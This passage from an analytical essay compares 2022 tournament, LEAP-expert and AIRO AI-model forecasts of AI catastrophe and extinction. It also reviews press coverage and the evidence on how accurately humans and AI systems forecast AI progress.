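| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
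| AIRO's AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, LEAP's experts are closer to the tournament's superforecasters than to its AI experts. AIRO's models, which FRI uses because they are about as accurate as superforecasters on its standard test, are close to the AI experts at every date. In the forecasts of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, LEAP's experts are again close to the tournament's superforecasters (10% compared with 9%), and AIRO's models are close to the tournament's experts (19% compared with 20%).

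In these figures, the forecasters with the good record are AI models, and their estimates of extinction risk are higher than the human experts'. "Experts are worried, forecasters are not" was a fair, if crude, summary of the medians in 2022, but it doesn't describe these results. The models may not have reached the AI experts' numbers independently, because they search the web before they answer and the tournament's results have been online since 2023.

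The 2030 figures need adjusting because the tournament's participants were forecasting a little over eight years ahead, and LEAP's experts about four and a half. Spread evenly over those periods, the 0.35% given by the tournament's AI experts is about 0.04% a year, and the 0.3% given by LEAP's experts is about 0.07%. So LEAP's experts gave a lower total risk by 2030 but a higher risk per year. For 2050 the adjustment makes little difference, and the yearly risk given by LEAP's experts is still less than half that given by the tournament's AI experts.

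None of this updates the 0.38% and 3% figures, which were forecasts of extinction. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%. If similar ratios held for LEAP's experts, their 5% would imply a rough estimate of 1% for extinction, between the two groups' answers in 2022.

FRI's post on LEAP's ninth survey gives only the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimate would be the most useful number for a journalist who wanted to know whether the gap had closed. The post does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict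 the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The result shows that superforecasters do not dismiss harm from AI in general, but it does not mean that they are now more worried than AI experts. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 16 million times as many as 50, and a forecaster who starts from the historical record will find many industrial accidents but no disaster of that size. METR's small survey in 2025 also found the two groups very far apart on extreme events.

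The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that superforecasters and AI experts gave similar forecasts of AI progress on most questions in LEAP's first surveys. Where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress.

### Which experts

LEAP's experts may be less worried than the tournament's AI experts because FRI chose different people. Economists and think-tank researchers made up more than half of the experts in the second survey. In its early surveys, FRI found no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. But the questions were mostly about AI's progress and its effects on work, science and medicine, so the professions could still disagree about catastrophe.

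Recruitment seems a more likely cause. FRI had found many of the tournament's experts through organisations that work on existential risk. AI experts in general may also have become less worried since 2022. Two surveys of different people can't distinguish between these explanations, but LEAP could eventually do so by asking the same panel the same question again.

Other groups that could equally be called experts have given higher estimates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Most of those surveyed were academics with no company affiliation, and Alexander uses this to answer people who suspect AI companies of inventing the danger to raise their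 share prices.

The survey is good evidence against that suspicion, but it can't be compared directly with LEAP, because its question, as Alexander quotes it, has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anybody dying. A journalist could therefore quote 2%, 5%, 12% or "at least 10%" as the expert median, each from a real survey. The figure depends on whether the experts are conference authors, a mixed panel or people recruited partly from the field of existential risk, and on what they are forecasting.

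### Harford reports AIRO

Harford, an economist who has written at length about Tetlock's research, described AIRO and gave its numbers in "The problem with P(doom)". He mentioned that Tetlock is part of the project. The column appeared on his website on 22 October, but he probably wrote it in September, because it refers to Hubinger's post as a couple of weeks old.

Harford reports that the AI forecasters "do not foresee our imminent demise". He says they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. At launch, the figure for AI by 2050 was 6%, but his other two figures match those at launch. AIRO's forecasts change from week to week, so he may have looked on a different date or made a mistake.

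The difference bears on Harford's worry, elsewhere in the column, that talk of doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In the launch figures, the models' forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about 70% as large as their forecast for a catastrophe of any kind. Dividing one median by another doesn't give an exact share, but AI evidently accounted for a large part of the risk in the models' forecasts. LEAP's experts agreed to some extent. Their median estimate of AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century was about 30% if progress was slow and 67% if it was rapid.

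The human estimates he quotes are Hubinger's and Hinton's p(doom) figures of 10% or more, and he gives no human forecasts of the catastrophes that AIRO covers. His readers learn that AI forecasters give fairly low estimates, but not that these put the risk by 2050 at three times the figure from LEAP's experts and about eight times the figure from the tournament's superforecasters in 2022. Harford says readers may or may not find the figures reassuring, but it would be odd to take much comfort from a 6% chance of losing at least 800 million people, which is equivalent to at least 48 million expected deaths.

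Harford is mainly concerned with what such forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention, to build a reputation and sometimes to make better decisions, and he doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates improves decisions much. His best example is a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because the company hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

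Harford quotes Hinton's remark that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" and agrees with it, so his column is closest to the reading that nobody knows. But his mainframe example supports a different objection, that even a correct probability wouldn't tell anyone what to do. Some professional forecasters share this objection. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome, and need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change that. LEAP tries to provide this information with its slow and rapid scenarios. If Harford had mentioned them, his readers would have seen a forecast that could inform a decision about how fast to let AI develop.

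Harford likes that AIRO includes smaller losses, which people can observe and which "might well tell us something about larger risks". Astronomers can use small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of big ones because the same process produces both. But LEAP's forecasters thought the smaller AI disasters would come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and an AI that deliberately set out to kill people would be a different process. If few power stations fail by 2035, that will be weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

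### Other coverage

A search found no other newspaper or magazine story about AIRO's forecasts, and none about LEAP's estimates of catastrophe. Journalists were more interested in the news that AI could forecast. On 16 September, the day of Shendruk's newsletter, The Economist published an article about AI beating some of the best human forecasters. De Neufville's essay quotes the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, in which Kevin Roose, who had written about p(doom) in 2023, called it "profound" that some AI systems now predict the future better than people.

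In November, Sandle's Digital Journal article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But the result doesn't show how likely the researchers think a disaster is. Someone who agreed with LEAP's median of 2% by 2050 could easily want AI to slow down, since people accept far less risk of a catastrophe on that scale from other technologies.

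### AI forecasters as good as people

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for publishing AIRO rests on the models' accuracy. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on the index that Harford had described, with no statistically significant difference between their scores. AI systems were also doing well against people who were forecasting at the same time, and on 20 August they held five of the top ten places, including first, in a summer contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such systems, had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best humans. He now changed his mind, writing that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

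Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters commercially, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024, which superforecasters made largely alone and hardly updated. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions are rich in data, which suits AI. The company has a commercial interest, but its point about teamwork is relevant to the gap. AI systems have matched superforecasters working alone, in conditions that didn't show them at their best, while the superforecasters who gave 0.38% had worked in teams for months.

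Even if AI systems fully matched superforecasters' accuracy, that wouldn't settle the question of extinction. Their track record on standard questions would have the same limits as the superforecasters' record. The results arguably make such a record less useful for choosing between estimates, since forecasters with similar scores have now given 0.73% and 6% for the same outcome by 2050. However, the superforecasters gave their answer before ChatGPT was released and might give a higher one today.

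Alexander discussed several kinds of question that AI forecasters have not yet been shown to answer well. When FRI tested AI systems about a year before his November 2026 essay, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" They have improved since, but the specialists he spoke to still thought them worse than top superforecasters at such questions. AIRO's estimate of how much the risk would rise if AI progress were faster is a forecast of this kind.

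Questions about AI itself are another weak point. Alexander calls the field a forecasting anomaly, where methods that work elsewhere fail and both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of very hard math problems, before the end of the year. In September OpenAI published an AI model's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

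### Todd scores the forecasts

Alexander took most of his examples of this from Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thought a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

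Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who had joined LEAP's panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted a lower score. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

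Whether expertise helped depended on which experts were asked, as it does with estimates of extinction. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Problem. That was nearly three decades too late, and it showed little sense of how fast their own field was moving. Newspapers often quote estimates of extinction from members of the same profession.

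Todd's method slightly exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, he could already tell that a year-end forecast was too low if AI had passed it, but he couldn't yet tell whether one was too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which covered the full year, found errors in both directions. Forecasters underestimated AI's scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, they expected 88% and the best model reached 81%. Still, most of the misses Todd lists are too big for the timing to explain.

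His ranking agrees with the results on the tournament's AI questions that FRI scored in 2025, and it covers more recent developments. If a good record on AI progress were enough to decide whom to believe about extinction, readers would have to trust company leaders over the AI experts, including Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that things go very badly at 25%. Few of the journalists who quote superforecasters' track record would accept that conclusion. They would be right to hesitate, because predicting when a product will be ready and judging whether it will be safe are different skills.

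Faster progress should nevertheless raise some estimates. LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5% likely if progress was rapid and 2% likely overall. Anyone who accepts their judgment and is persuaded by Todd that rapid progress has become more likely should now put the risk above 2%.

Todd's list also includes a prediction that most forecasters got right. They expected that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't, even though the technology improved much faster than they expected. This fits the sceptics' argument in FRI's 2024 study that the world usually changes slowly and that powerful AI may take a long time to displace people. One correct forecast over 18 months is weak evidence about the rest of the century, but the argument about slow change is the part of the sceptics' case that rapid AI progress has not yet undermined.
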